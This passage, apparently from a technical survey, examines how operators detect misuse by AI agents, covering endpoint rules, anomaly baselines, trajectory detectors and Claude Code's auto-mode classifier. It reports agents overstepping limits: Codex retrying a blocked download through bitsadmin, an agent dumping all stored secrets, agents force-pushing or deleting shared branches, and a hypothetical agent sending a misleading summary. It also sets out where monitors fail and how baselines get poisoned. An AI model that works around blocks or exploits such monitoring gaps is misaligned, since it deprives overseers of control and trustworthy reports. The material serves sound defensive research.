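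Momeni and colleagues compared generated and handmade training data for detecting reverse shells, attacks in which the victim's computer connects to the attacker's and gives it a command prompt. They tested on a year of Google's investigations, which included legitimate commands that closely resembled attacks. Training on the generated data gave an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for data that an expert had spent several days collecting. Google also retrained a model daily on analysts' verdicts. Over a year of commands, it detected 53 reverse shells and raised 30 false alarms, while a model that was not retrained detected 43 and raised 107.

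Researchers were surprised to find that a simple model that counts short runs of words did as well as models that use embeddings. They think that embedding a long command can obscure the few words that reveal the attack.

In Google's detector for living-off-the-land attacks, the loose rules reduce about six billion log events a day to 2,000. The classifier and the removal of duplicates then reduce these to about one ticket a week for analysts. The low number of tickets is not evidence of accuracy, because Google sets the threshold to keep the number manageable. Momeni and colleagues left this detector out of their long-term measurement of precision because it was too new. Past investigations are also an incomplete test set, since they contain only the attacks that somebody noticed.

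Generated examples could also help detect agent misuse, because few companies have a collection of real cases to train on. But a classifier trained on them would learn only the kinds of misuse that the analyst thought of or the model generated.

### When the rules meet legitimate agents

Coding agents have changed what legitimate activity looks like on a developer's computer. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days in June 2026 on Windows computers running the company's endpoint software. Sophos counted the computers on which programs started by AI agents triggered detection rules. Among rules that block an action, 56.2% of hits concerned credential access, such as reading stored passwords, and 28.8% concerned execution, which means running code in ways that attackers favour. Among silent rules, which record an event without blocking it, 38.5% of hits concerned evasion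 and 34.0% concerned command and control, which normally means contact with an attacker's server.

One rule accounted for 42.6% of the credential hits. It blocks programs that use a Windows service to decrypt the login data saved in a browser. In Sophos's example, Claude Code was using the browsing skill from GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for agents. The skill decrypts this data to automate a browser session. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but still thinks blocking it was right. Another rule, more than five years old, detects an odd way of formatting text that attackers used to disguise PowerShell commands. Agents now write PowerShell in a similar style, and Sophos has adjusted the rule to reduce false positives.

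In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer from Python's official website using certutil, which Sophos blocked. It tried several variations over the next ten minutes and then switched to bitsadmin, which Sophos also blocked. This kind of persistence used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple malicious script, but harmless agents now routinely persist in the same way. The switch can still matter for monitoring, because if the operator meant the block to forbid such downloads, an agent that looks for another route is exceeding its authority, even if the file is harmless. The agent may not realise this, though, because a block by security software can look like an ordinary technical failure.

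Sophos does not report how many computers ran agents without triggering a rule, so the shares it reports show which rules agents trigger but not how often they trigger them. Some cases also remained unclear. For example, the coding tool Cursor tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not confirm why without seeing the script.

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) covers about 16.9 million alerts. It comes from Intezer, which sells automated alert triage. Only about 73,000 of the alerts (0.43%) concerned AI tools, but their number grew by 685% between February and June 2026. Intezer classified 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, meaning the activity was legitimate, 5.8% as genuine risks, and 0.02% as real attacks.

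The noise included ransomware alerts triggered by Anthropic's own signed installer. High severity was a poor guide to danger. One rule at one customer produced 55% of the alerts with a "critical" verdict, because a developer's coding agent was setting up its working environment. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) also describes agents as a growing source of work for analysts, with 2.5 times as many leads as manual activity. In its announcement of the report, however, CrowdStrike says that leads from agents grew 2.5 times as fast as leads from manual activity.

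Intezer's 0.02% amounts to about 15 alerts, and none of the confirmed attacks came from a company's own agent. The attacks used AI in other ways, such as phishing emails that used the names of AI companies. The figure therefore does not estimate how often agents misuse their tools. If an agent forwarded a customer list by email and no rule triggered an alert, the incident would not be in the data.

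The 5.8% are more relevant here. To get a single access token, one agent copied every secret in the Mac's password store into a temporary file. There was no attacker, and the agent was trying to do its job, so this looks like overreach. Endpoint detection can therefore detect some cases of overreach. The main risk in this group was agents running with their approval prompts switched off, but that setting was also the largest source of false positives. An alert about it indicates that a safeguard is missing, but not that the agent has done anything wrong.

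Companies may want to exempt agents from the rules because there are so many false alerts. The Hacker News, in its account of the Sophos findings, suggests relaxing execution rules for known agents based on the parent program, the agent's working folder or the reputation of the download site, while keeping the rules on credentials. This would remove many false alerts, but an exemption based only on the parent would still apply after a prompt injection, because the parent would be the same trusted program. The suspicious steps in the case Elastic investigated also appeared as ordinary events under a trusted coding agent. CISA's red teams often find that companies have exempted PsExec, a tool for running commands on other computers, so attackers can use it to move through the network undetected. An exemption for downloads from Python's official site would be much safer than one for everything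 Codex does.

### What carries over to agents

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, give a simple argument for why better rules about behaviour may not be enough. They were working on a different problem, how to find AI agents that employees run without approval. They divide what a monitor can observe about a program $p$ into its behaviour $\beta(p)$, such as the programs it starts and the timing of its connections, and its identity $\iota(p)$, such as the name of the online service it contacts. Two programs $a$ and $b$ are "behavioural twins" if they behave the same but have different identities. Any detector $f$ that uses only behaviour must then treat them alike:

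$$\beta(a) = \beta(b) \;\Rightarrow\; f(\beta(a)) = f(\beta(b))$$

Canale and Soulis ran ordinary scripts that behaved exactly like their test agents but contacted a service other than an AI model. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every script as an agent. The test was small and ran on one computer, and they accept that a richer detector might find timing differences that their rules ignored.

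Agent misuse can also look identical to legitimate use, but here the missing information is the user's request. Codex's download of Python could have the same command, parent process and destination whether the developer or a web page had asked for it. More training data would not help a classifier that sees only those three features. Ongun and colleagues could train on single commands because experts could usually label them from the command line. An analyst labeling an agent's commands without knowing the request would often have to guess, which would make the training labels unreliable.

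*ADR* (2026) proposes a way to detect attacks on agents in companies. Its sensor reads the local files where tools such as Cursor and Claude Code store their sessions, and recovers the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning and the tool calls. However, an agent that can edit those files could change the evidence.

If the refund agent's tools are all web services, it may never run a command that endpoint detection could record. Fishbein notes a similar problem with employees, who rarely trigger endpoint detection when they paste documents into AI tools or give outside AI applications access to their accounts, even though company data leaves this way. If the refund agent had a shell and used a command to upload the customer list, the destination would appear in the command line and a rule could flag it. But in case B (the customer list goes to an outsider), the list leaves by email, so there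 is no command to inspect.

A company could still apply these methods to tool calls by treating an email's recipient like a command's arguments. In case B, a rule that allows only known recipients would flag the outside address, and a classifier like the one from Ongun and colleagues might find it unusual. Both methods would work less well if the agent also answered customers, because it would have a legitimate reason to write to new addresses every day.

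In case C (customer rows in the email to Dana), a rule that looks for names next to home addresses in the body would probably find rows the agent copied unchanged but could miss the same details in a paraphrase. An embedding-based classifier might miss two or three rows in a long summary, as Momeni and colleagues found with long commands.

These methods cannot detect Case D (the false summary), because every sentence in the email could appear in an honest summary of a week with few complaints.

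## Comparing a session with the agent's normal behaviour

Command classifiers need examples of attacks, which few companies have for their agents. Most do have thousands of ordinary sessions, which anomaly detection uses to build a baseline, a statistical description of normal behaviour. It then flags whatever departs from that baseline. In principle this can find misuse that nobody anticipated, but it also flags new behaviour that is harmless.

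### Profiles, system calls and masqueraders

The idea goes back to Denning (1987), who argued in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* that people who exploit a system's weaknesses have to use it abnormally, so records of use should reveal them. Denning's model keeps a profile of each user's normal activity. For a count, such as the number of records read in a session, the profile can hold the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely the count usually varies. The system then flags any count at least $d$ standard deviations from the mean. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often normal behaviour can trigger this, whatever the shape of the distribution:

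$$P(|x-\mu| \geq d\sigma) \leq \frac{1}{d^2}$$

With $d = 4$ the limit is 6.25%, although the real rate is usually much lower. If the refund agent reads 40 tickets in an average session, with a standard deviation of 5, the system would flag a session with 60 reads. That would catch an agent that copied the customer list one record at a time, but not one that fetched the whole list in a single call.

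Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, looked at the order of system calls instead of totals. System calls are the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. Their method slides a short window along a record of normal use and stores which calls follow which, and at what distance. It then counts the pairs in a new record that are not among those stored. In their example, replacing the fourth of eight calls with a different one creates four unseen pairs out of a possible 18, or 22%.

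The researchers built the database for the mail program sendmail from 112 test messages that covered as many legitimate variations as they could think of. These messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries, so the program's normal behaviour was very repetitive. With a window of 11 calls, between 0.3% and 5.3% of pairs were unseen in successful intrusions into sendmail. A harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, produced 2.3% unseen pairs, a higher share than in two of the six recorded intrusions.

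Forrest and colleagues expected the method to work because a program's code is static, so its system calls happen at fixed places. An agent has no such code to fix the order of its tool calls. The researchers also expected the method to miss an intruder who used someone else's account, because the programs would then run normally.

That second problem, known as masquerade detection, is closer to the misuse of an agent's tools. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, had no records of real masqueraders, so they simulated them. They collected 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users, chose 50 users as targets, and inserted stretches of the other 20 users' commands into the targets' records. The first 5,000 commands of each target served as the baseline, and the detectors had to judge the rest in blocks of 100. The test was hard because the simulated intruders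 were ordinary people doing ordinary work. Almost half of the commands in the baseline data appeared under only one user, which makes an unfamiliar command a useful clue but also shows how much legitimate users differ. For privacy reasons, the researchers collected only the names of commands, not their arguments.

### A surprise score for the refund agent

One of the methods that Schonlau and colleagues compared uses the probability that one command follows another. A simple score of this kind measures how surprising a sequence of calls is:

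$$S = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(c_i \mid c_{i-1})$$

Here $c_i$ is the $i$-th step, $c_0$ is the start of the session and $c_n$ its end. The probabilities come from past sessions. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, so an analyst can see how much each step contributed. The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means the sequence is half as likely.

Suppose the refund agent always starts by reading the tickets. In 80% of past sessions it then sends an email, and in 20% it first looks something up in the customer list. After an email, the session ends 99% of the time, and 1% of the time the agent sends another.

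| Case | Steps after reading the tickets | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (legitimate) and D (false summary) | Email, end | 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79 | 0.3 bits |
| C (customer rows sent to Dana) | Lookup, email, end | 0.2 × 1 × 0.99 = 0.20 | 2.3 bits |
| B (customer list sent to an outsider) | Lookup, email, email, end | 0.2 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.002 | 9.0 bits |

Case B stands out clearly. But at a probability of 0.002, about 20 of every 10,000 legitimate sessions will have the same steps, perhaps because the user asked for a copy to be sent to a second colleague. Even if all ten harmful sessions in 10,000 were like case B, an alert at 9 bits would flag two legitimate sessions for each harmful one. Case C is no more surprising than any other session with a lookup, and case D is as unsurprising as a session can be.

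The score improves if it treats an email to Dana and an email to an outside address as different steps. The agent may never have written to an outsider before, though, and a probability of zero would make the surprise infinite. Schonlau and colleagues handle unseen transitions by adjusting the estimate (the index for the individual user is left out here):

$$p_{jk} = \frac{N_{jk} + v\,q_k}{N_j + v}$$

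Here $N_{jk}$ is the number of times step $k$ followed step $j$, $N_j$ is the number of times $j$ occurred, and $q_k$ is how common $k$ is overall, which draws on other users' behaviour. The number $v$ sets how much weight $q_k$ gets. If the agent has sent Dana 1,000 emails and never followed one with an email to an outsider, then with $q_k = 0.001$ and $v = 10$ the probability of doing so is about 0.00001. This step adds about 17 bits, which makes case B easy to detect.

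Adding detail to each step does not always improve detection. If every step included the full text of the email, every email would be new and the score would flag all of them. The sum also grows with every step, so a long legitimate session can outscore a short harmful one. Dividing by the number of steps fixes this but hides a single bad step in a long session. Scoring short windows of calls and keeping the highest score is safer.

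In an early test on Unix commands, the transition method detected about 78% of the intruders' blocks and flagged about 6.6% of the legitimate ones. At that rate, 9,990 legitimate refund sessions would produce about 660 false alarms.

### Unusual does not mean malicious

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) tried to explain why organisations rarely used machine learning to find anomalies on their networks, although researchers had published a great deal about it. Sommer and Paxson argue that machine learning is better at finding more of what it has already seen than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and legitimate mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity. It can report that some activity differs from its training data, but someone still has to work out whether the difference matters, a problem they call the semantic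 gap. Network traffic varies so much that harmless novelties turn up all the time, and an analyst has to spend time on each one. They still see a use for anomaly detection, and advise researchers to aim it at a specific threat in a specific environment.

Many of an agent's departures from its normal behaviour are mistakes, such as calling the wrong tool, repeating a step or carrying on after it has finished. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a detector for these errors. They took successful sessions in areas such as mathematics, coding and web navigation, had one step of each altered, and used a language model to continue the session from there. This gave them 63,484 sessions, half normal and half anomalous. The anomalies divide about equally into failed tasks, wasted steps and "unwarranted continuation", in which the agent carries on although the task is finished or impossible.

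TrajAD is a small language model, Qwen3-4B, trained further on these sessions. At regular intervals it reads the session so far, decides whether something has gone wrong and, if so, identifies the first bad step, so that the agent can go back to the step before it. On new sessions from the same kinds of task, it reached an average F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the same model without the extra training. It correctly identified both the bad step and what was wrong with it in 54% of cases, while none of the models without the extra training reached 10%.

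None of these anomalies is an attack, so the results do not show how well TrajAD would detect one. A prompt injection can produce an efficient session with no failed calls or wasted steps. Only unwarranted continuation, where an agent invents a plan after losing a necessary tool, closely resembles overreach. TrajAD also learns from labelled examples of both normal and anomalous sessions, so it does not rely on a baseline in Denning's sense.

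Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a detector only on good sessions, 5,752 of them. One part of it turns the user's task into a list of 128 numbers. Another part reads the steps in order, condenses them into a list of the same length, and tries to reconstruct the steps from that list. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; d(v_T, v_\tau) - d(v_T, v_{\tau'}) + 1\big) + 0.5 \cdot \mathrm{MSE}(s, \hat{s})$$

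where $v_T$ represents the task, $v_\tau$ its own session and $v_{\tau'}$ a session from a different task, and $d$ is the distance between them. The first term is small when a task is much closer to its own session than to other tasks' sessions. MSE is the average squared difference between the steps $s$ and the reconstruction $\hat{s}$, and it is small when the sequence resembles those the detector has learned. Both terms contributed. F1 was 0.82 with only the matching term, 0.75 with only the reconstruction term and 0.92 with both.

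To create anomalies for the main test, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good sessions. In one example, the agent closes the music app halfway through a request about new releases and charts. Trajectory Guard's F1 on this test was also 0.92, slightly below the best language model judge at 0.95. It took 32 milliseconds per session, while the fastest judge took 557. Simpler detectors that averaged the embeddings of all steps got no higher than 0.69, because the average diluted the bad steps. Trajectory Guard did worse on longer sessions, with its F1 falling from 0.96 for sessions of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with more than ten.

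Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on real attacks. It flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked sessions from the security benchmark RAS-Eval, and 92% of 184 logs of failures in multi-agent systems. Neither set contained normal sessions, so the tests give no false positive rate, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. This is a serious gap because a detector that has learned to reconstruct one style of session may reconstruct another style badly, whether or not the session was attacked.

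### Learning a workflow

*TraceAegis* is meant to detect attacks as well as errors, and its baseline is easier to inspect than a neural network's. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) demonstrate it on an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent looks up the valid symptom keywords, uses a tool to find which departments fit, and then fetches a checklist from each department. TraceAegis sorts these tools into levels using records of normal sessions. Tools on one level lead to tools on the next, but those on the same level can be used in any order. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the agent might therefore fetch the orthopaedics and psychiatry checklists in either order. TraceAegis splits this session into two shorter units, each ending in one department, so it does not have to learn every possible combination of departments.

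A language model then writes down the conditions under which each unit normally occurs, such as knee or arm pain for orthopaedics. When a new session arrives, TraceAegis first checks whether all its units have occurred before. If they have, a language model checks whether the conditions match. Without splitting sessions into units, F1 with the model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.95 to 0.50.

The test data came from this agent and another that handles purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for each. Half of the abnormal sessions came from forbidden requests, such as a search for sensitive files, or from malicious tool responses. The other half used familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as recommending psychiatry for back pain. Either an attacker or an ordinary fault could cause such a mix-up.

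With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis found 289 of the 300 abnormal hospital sessions, compared with 233 when the researchers just asked the same model to judge the sessions. The published precision and accuracy imply about ten false alarms among 300 normal sessions, or 3%. On the purchasing data, TraceAegis found all 150 forbidden or malicious sessions with every model the researchers tried. It found fewer of the 150 mix-ups, ranging from 64 with Gemma-3-27B to 130 with DeepSeek-V3.

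Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tried TraceAegis in a company's red-team exercise against an agent that looks for security holes in software. In one attack, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running its checks, so that ordinary calls happened in an abnormal order. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such disturbances, but they give no false positive rate for this test.

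All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow, so their behaviour has much of the regularity that made system calls predictable. A refund agent with a single job is similar, so TraceAegis would probably detect the unfamiliar second email in case B. It might miss case C. When comparing conditions, the language model is instructed to tolerate extra items that do not affect the main behaviour, and it could treat a few customer rows added to a summary as such items.

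### What the calls contain

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how much a detector improves when it has access to the content of tool calls. The main dataset was again RAS-Eval, with 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones across 80 tasks. The attacker had changed a call's arguments, its response or, in 82% of cases, both. One version of the detector received only metadata (the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the response). Another received embeddings of the first 512 characters of the arguments and of the response. Both versions were trained on labelled normal and attacked sessions.

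Zavrak first tried graph neural networks, which treat each call as a point and pass information along the links between calls. The links join consecutive calls, and calls where the output of one appears in the arguments of another. Zavrak also tried tree ensembles, the family that includes random forests. The ensembles received only the average and maximum of the embeddings over the whole session, so they had no information about order.

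| What the detector used | AUROC on tasks absent from training | AUROC on a random split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata, graph attention network | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content, graph attention network | 0.891 | 0.992 |
| Content, best graph network | 0.917 | not reported |
| Content, best tree ensemble | 0.975 | not reported |

The two columns differ in how Zavrak divided the data. A random split can put sessions from the same task in both the training and the test data. Since tasks use different tools, the detector can then learn to recognise tasks instead of attacks. When Zavrak kept all sessions of a task on the same side of the split, the metadata result fell from 0.898 to 0.640, which is not far above guessing. An operator who tests a detector on last month's tasks could be misled in the same way.

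The content of the tool calls helped detection far more than their structure did. A network that ignored the links between calls scored 0.896, about the same as the graph networks, and logistic regression matched the best of them. For system calls, order alone was enough to reveal intrusions. In RAS-Eval, the attacker mostly changes what the calls contain, so their order gives a detector little evidence of an attack.

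Even the result of 0.975 leaves many false alarms. The best tree ensemble caught 93% of the attacked sessions but also flagged 7% of the normal ones. At these rates, it would catch about nine of the ten harmful refund sessions and raise about 700 false alarms. Some attacks were also much harder to find than the average suggests. In one run, a graph network caught 87% of the attacks that changed both arguments and responses, but only 37% of those that changed arguments alone, for instance by substituting another file path. An email with a normal body but a different recipient would probably also be hard to catch.

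A detector could also score well on this data by learning to recognise one model's style, because all the attacked sessions came from glm-4-flash, while the normal ones came from eight models. Zavrak checked whether metadata could identify glm-4-flash among the normal sessions and got an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing. This suggests that the metadata doesn't reveal the model, but the check didn't cover the content, where a model's style is most likely to show and where the high scores come from. There were too few normal glm-4-flash sessions for Zavrak to repeat the test with that model alone.

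On another dataset, ATBench, which has about equal numbers of safe and unsafe sessions, the best AUROC was only 0.784. Zavrak attributes this to shorter sessions and subtler attacks. It could also be that the detector had partly learned to recognise glm-4-flash, so 0.975 is best read as an upper estimate until someone tests attacks on several models.

Content features would help with case C only if the customer rows came early in the email. In Zavrak's setup, the embedding reflects only the first 512 characters of the arguments, so it would miss rows at the end of a long summary. Content features would hardly help with case D, because an embedding mainly captures a text's topic, and a false summary of refund tickets has the same topic as an accurate one.

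A count over several weeks might do better on case D. If the summaries usually attribute a third of refunds to one faulty product and that share suddenly drops to almost nothing, a profile like Denning's would flag the change. But the share would also drop if the product had been repaired, and there would be no change to flag if the agent had always played down complaints.

### What spoils a baseline

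Agents do many different things, and a rare task can look like misuse. Once a quarter, someone may ask the refund agent to break down refunds by region and send the result to the company's tax adviser. The agent then has to read the customer list and write to an outside address, as in case B.

A model update can suddenly change normal behaviour. Forrest and colleagues treated each of their databases as specific to one software version and configuration. Suppose a new model consults the customer list in 60% of refund sessions instead of 20%. With the old baseline, the monitor would rate many more sessions as slightly suspicious. With a new baseline, a lookup adds only 0.7 bits of surprise instead of 2.3, so case C becomes even harder to notice. New tools cause a similar problem, because TraceAegis treats any previously unseen unit as a violation. Each new tool would set off alarms until someone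 had collected normal sessions that use it.

The worst problem is misuse that is already common, because it becomes part of the baseline. For example, one refund agent may find that pasting rows of customer data into the summary earns better feedback, and other copies that can see its work may start to imitate it.

If a surprise score counted emails with customer rows as a separate kind of step, each one would add 5.6 bits when they made up 2% of the emails. Once the habit had spread to 40% of the emails, each one would add only 1.3 bits, less than a harmless lookup in the customer list. A baseline learned from these sessions would treat case C as normal.

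### Keeping a baseline usable

An operator can reduce the variety by keeping a separate baseline for each task or role. The quarterly breakdown for the tax adviser would then have its own baseline, and an outside recipient would still be suspicious in an ordinary refund session. This follows Sommer and Paxson's advice to keep the scope narrow, but it leaves less data for each baseline. A useful baseline for a quarterly task will take a long time to build. The operator's system also has to assign the task label, because an agent that can label its own session could choose a label under which its actions look normal.

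Peer comparison deals with changes that affect all agents at once. One of the scores that Schonlau and colleagues describe weights each command by

$$1 - \frac{U_k}{U}$$

where $U_k$ is the number of users who have used command $k$ and $U$ is the number of all users. In a company with forty copies of the refund agent, a step that all forty take has a weight of 0, and a step that only one takes has a weight of 0.975. If a model update changes all the copies in the same way, the new behaviour soon stops looking suspicious. The same property makes the score useless against a habit that has spread, since a bad habit shared by all forty copies would also get a weight of 0. It would help to keep a few copies that cannot see the others' work and use them for comparison, though this would not reveal a habit that came with the model.

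Baselines also need regular retraining, but Schonlau and colleagues point out that it is risky to add every session that raised no alarm. A masquerader who mostly types common commands can stay below the threshold and gradually get their own commands into the baseline. Schonlau and colleagues therefore used two thresholds for the score that weights unusual commands. A block of commands raised an alarm if it scored above 0.23, but it entered the baseline only if it scored below −0.05. TraceAegis lacks such a safeguard, and its rules for learning from new sessions only add relations between tools. If a harmful sequence gets into the records of normal sessions, the operator has to remove it and rebuild the baseline.

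An operator could also build the baseline from test tasks, much as Forrest and colleagues did with their 112 messages. After each model update, the refund agent could work through a fixed set of invented tickets, and staff could check the results before using the sessions as a baseline. This keeps attackers and other agents out of the data, but the baseline covers only the variations the testers thought of.

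Having people review real sessions is slower but covers what users ask for, and it produces labels for training a classifier. In Zavrak's experiments, a graph network given only a tenth of the RAS-Eval labels reached an AUROC of 0.80. Training it first on unlabelled normal sessions did not help and gave an AUROC of 0.69. Reviewers need to compare each session with the written statement of the agent's authority. If they judge it by what agents usually do, they will approve a bad habit once it is common enough.

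## Checking each action against the user's request

A baseline can flag a rare action that the user asked for and accept a common one that nobody asked for. A monitor can avoid both errors by checking whether the user authorised the action. To do this, it needs the user's request and a way to interpret it, usually a second language model.

Several groups have tested one such system, Claude Code's auto mode. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or edits files. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic observed that people stop paying close attention to what they approve over time. In auto mode, a separate language model, called a classifier, decides instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code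 Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Which actions reach the classifier

Auto mode first applies any rules the user has set for particular tools. It then approves actions that only read. It also approves edits to files inside the project folder, except for a short list of protected files, because the user can review those edits later through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and edits elsewhere on the computer.

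The user's own rules could defeat this arrangement. Many people had told Claude Code to allow every command that starts with `python`, which reduces approval prompts but permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. While auto mode is on, it suspends such broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run `npm test`.

The classifier checks each action against a list of block rules, then against a list of exceptions, and then against the user's request. The March 2026 version had more than twenty block rules. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on code or credentials the agent has no reason to trust, bypassing review, and interfering with other people's work. The exceptions cover routine actions that technically match a rule, such as installing packages the project already lists.

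The last and hardest step is checking each action against the user's request. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. When a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", the agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. The classifier should block this because the deletion is hard to undo and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Similarly, it should treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than permission to make a fix.

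The list of block rules has grown since March. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it now includes opening a tunnel that makes a local service public, as happened on the laptop that Elastic investigated. In auto mode, the classifier would probably have blocked that tunnel unless the developer had asked for it. For a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, a request is no longer enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

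### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tools' results. Anthropic removes the prose because an agent could use it to argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. It removes the tool results because they can contain injected instructions. Suppose a file tells the agent to post the contents of `.env`, where developers often keep passwords, to some web address "for validation". The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the resulting tool call, which it has enough reason to block because the call sends passwords to an address the user never mentioned.

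When Anthropic also gave the classifier the prose and the tool results, it did worse on cases of overreach. When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions users had plainly asked for because it had no request to compare them with.

Under the chosen design, if the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found it in a query or made it up. Anthropic later added a rule for an especially risky version of this problem. If a command would delete a whole folder and takes the folder's name from a variable, the classifier blocks it unless the variable's value appears in the classifier's input. The agent can then try again with the full path written out.

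Claude Code now gives the classifier some of the missing facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks whether any exists and tells the classifier. It also checks whether an upload is going to a public or private repository. Operators can attach notes to tool results for the classifier to read, and the classifier receives the project's CLAUDE.md file, which contains standing instructions for the agent.

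Subagents need extra checks because the main agent's instructions appear where a user's message normally would, so any task looks fully authorised. The classifier checks these instructions before the subagent starts, while it can still compare them with what the user wrote. It then checks each action, and reviews the subagent's whole history before the results go back to the main agent.

A separate detector scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any. To succeed, an injection has to get past the detector, redirect the agent, and produce a tool call that still looks like something the user wanted.

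### The fast filter and the second stage

Running a careful check on every command would be slow and expensive, so the classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a single yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. The action runs unless the model flags it, in which case the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason before deciding. Since only the final instruction changes, the system can reuse almost all the processing from the first stage.

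Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage only looks at actions that the first has flagged, so it can reduce false positives but cannot recover a miss. If $m_1$ is the miss rate of the first stage and $m_2$ is the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage wrongly releases, the overall miss rate is

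$$m = m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,m_2$$

For the 52 real cases, this gives an $m_2$ of about 11%, the share of dangerous actions flagged by the first stage that the second stage releases. The second stage also releases about 95% of the flagged legitimate actions. For the synthetic leaks, $m_2$ is only about 4%, perhaps because users rarely want to send secrets to a stranger.

The 17% figure is rough because it represents about nine actions. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

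In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but counted loosely related approval as consent. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The request is related to the action but does not mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated this as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewriting the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

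This error is hard to avoid because requests are usually short. Almost anything an overreaching agent does is somehow related to the user's goal, so the classifier will nearly always find words in the request that seem to allow it. The classifier has to decide how much those words allow, and two careful people might disagree about that.

### After a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a denial instead of the tool's result, along with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent therefore cannot mistake the block for a technical fault, as Codex might have done in Sophos's example. In most sessions since version 2.1.208, the agent receives only the words "Blocked by classifier" instead of a written explanation. This gives it less help in finding a safe alternative, but also in getting past the check.

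Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in one session, and the user then has to approve actions by hand. In many unattended runs, nobody is there to do so. In March, Claude Code ended such runs at that point, but it now lets them continue without the blocked action. Operators who leave agents running overnight should therefore treat repeated denials as an alert, since an agent may keep trying until morning.

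A strict classifier is easier to tolerate because a false positive usually leads to only one retry. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But most of these denials could also be errors. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of legitimate actions and its errors are independent, a session with 25 such actions has a 9.5% chance ($1 - 0.996^{25}$) of at least one false block.

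### Comparison with human approval

The alternative to a monitor that misses 17% of dangerous actions is often a person clicking "approve". To compare the two, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without ever running the command.

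The testers refused 143 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers may be more careful on their own computers. The difference may be small, though, since by August real users were approving 97% of requests. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. People seem to review properly when they get one substantial question instead of many small ones.

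The study does not show how many legitimate commands the testers or the classifier would have refused, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so they rarely tested how well the classifier could judge the limits of a user's consent. The classifier still let 11% of them through, as Willison (2026) points out.

Apollo Research tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. Its staff inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic one set of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic never had access to. The classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets of attacks,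 the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence of progress, because the other set had guided the improvements.

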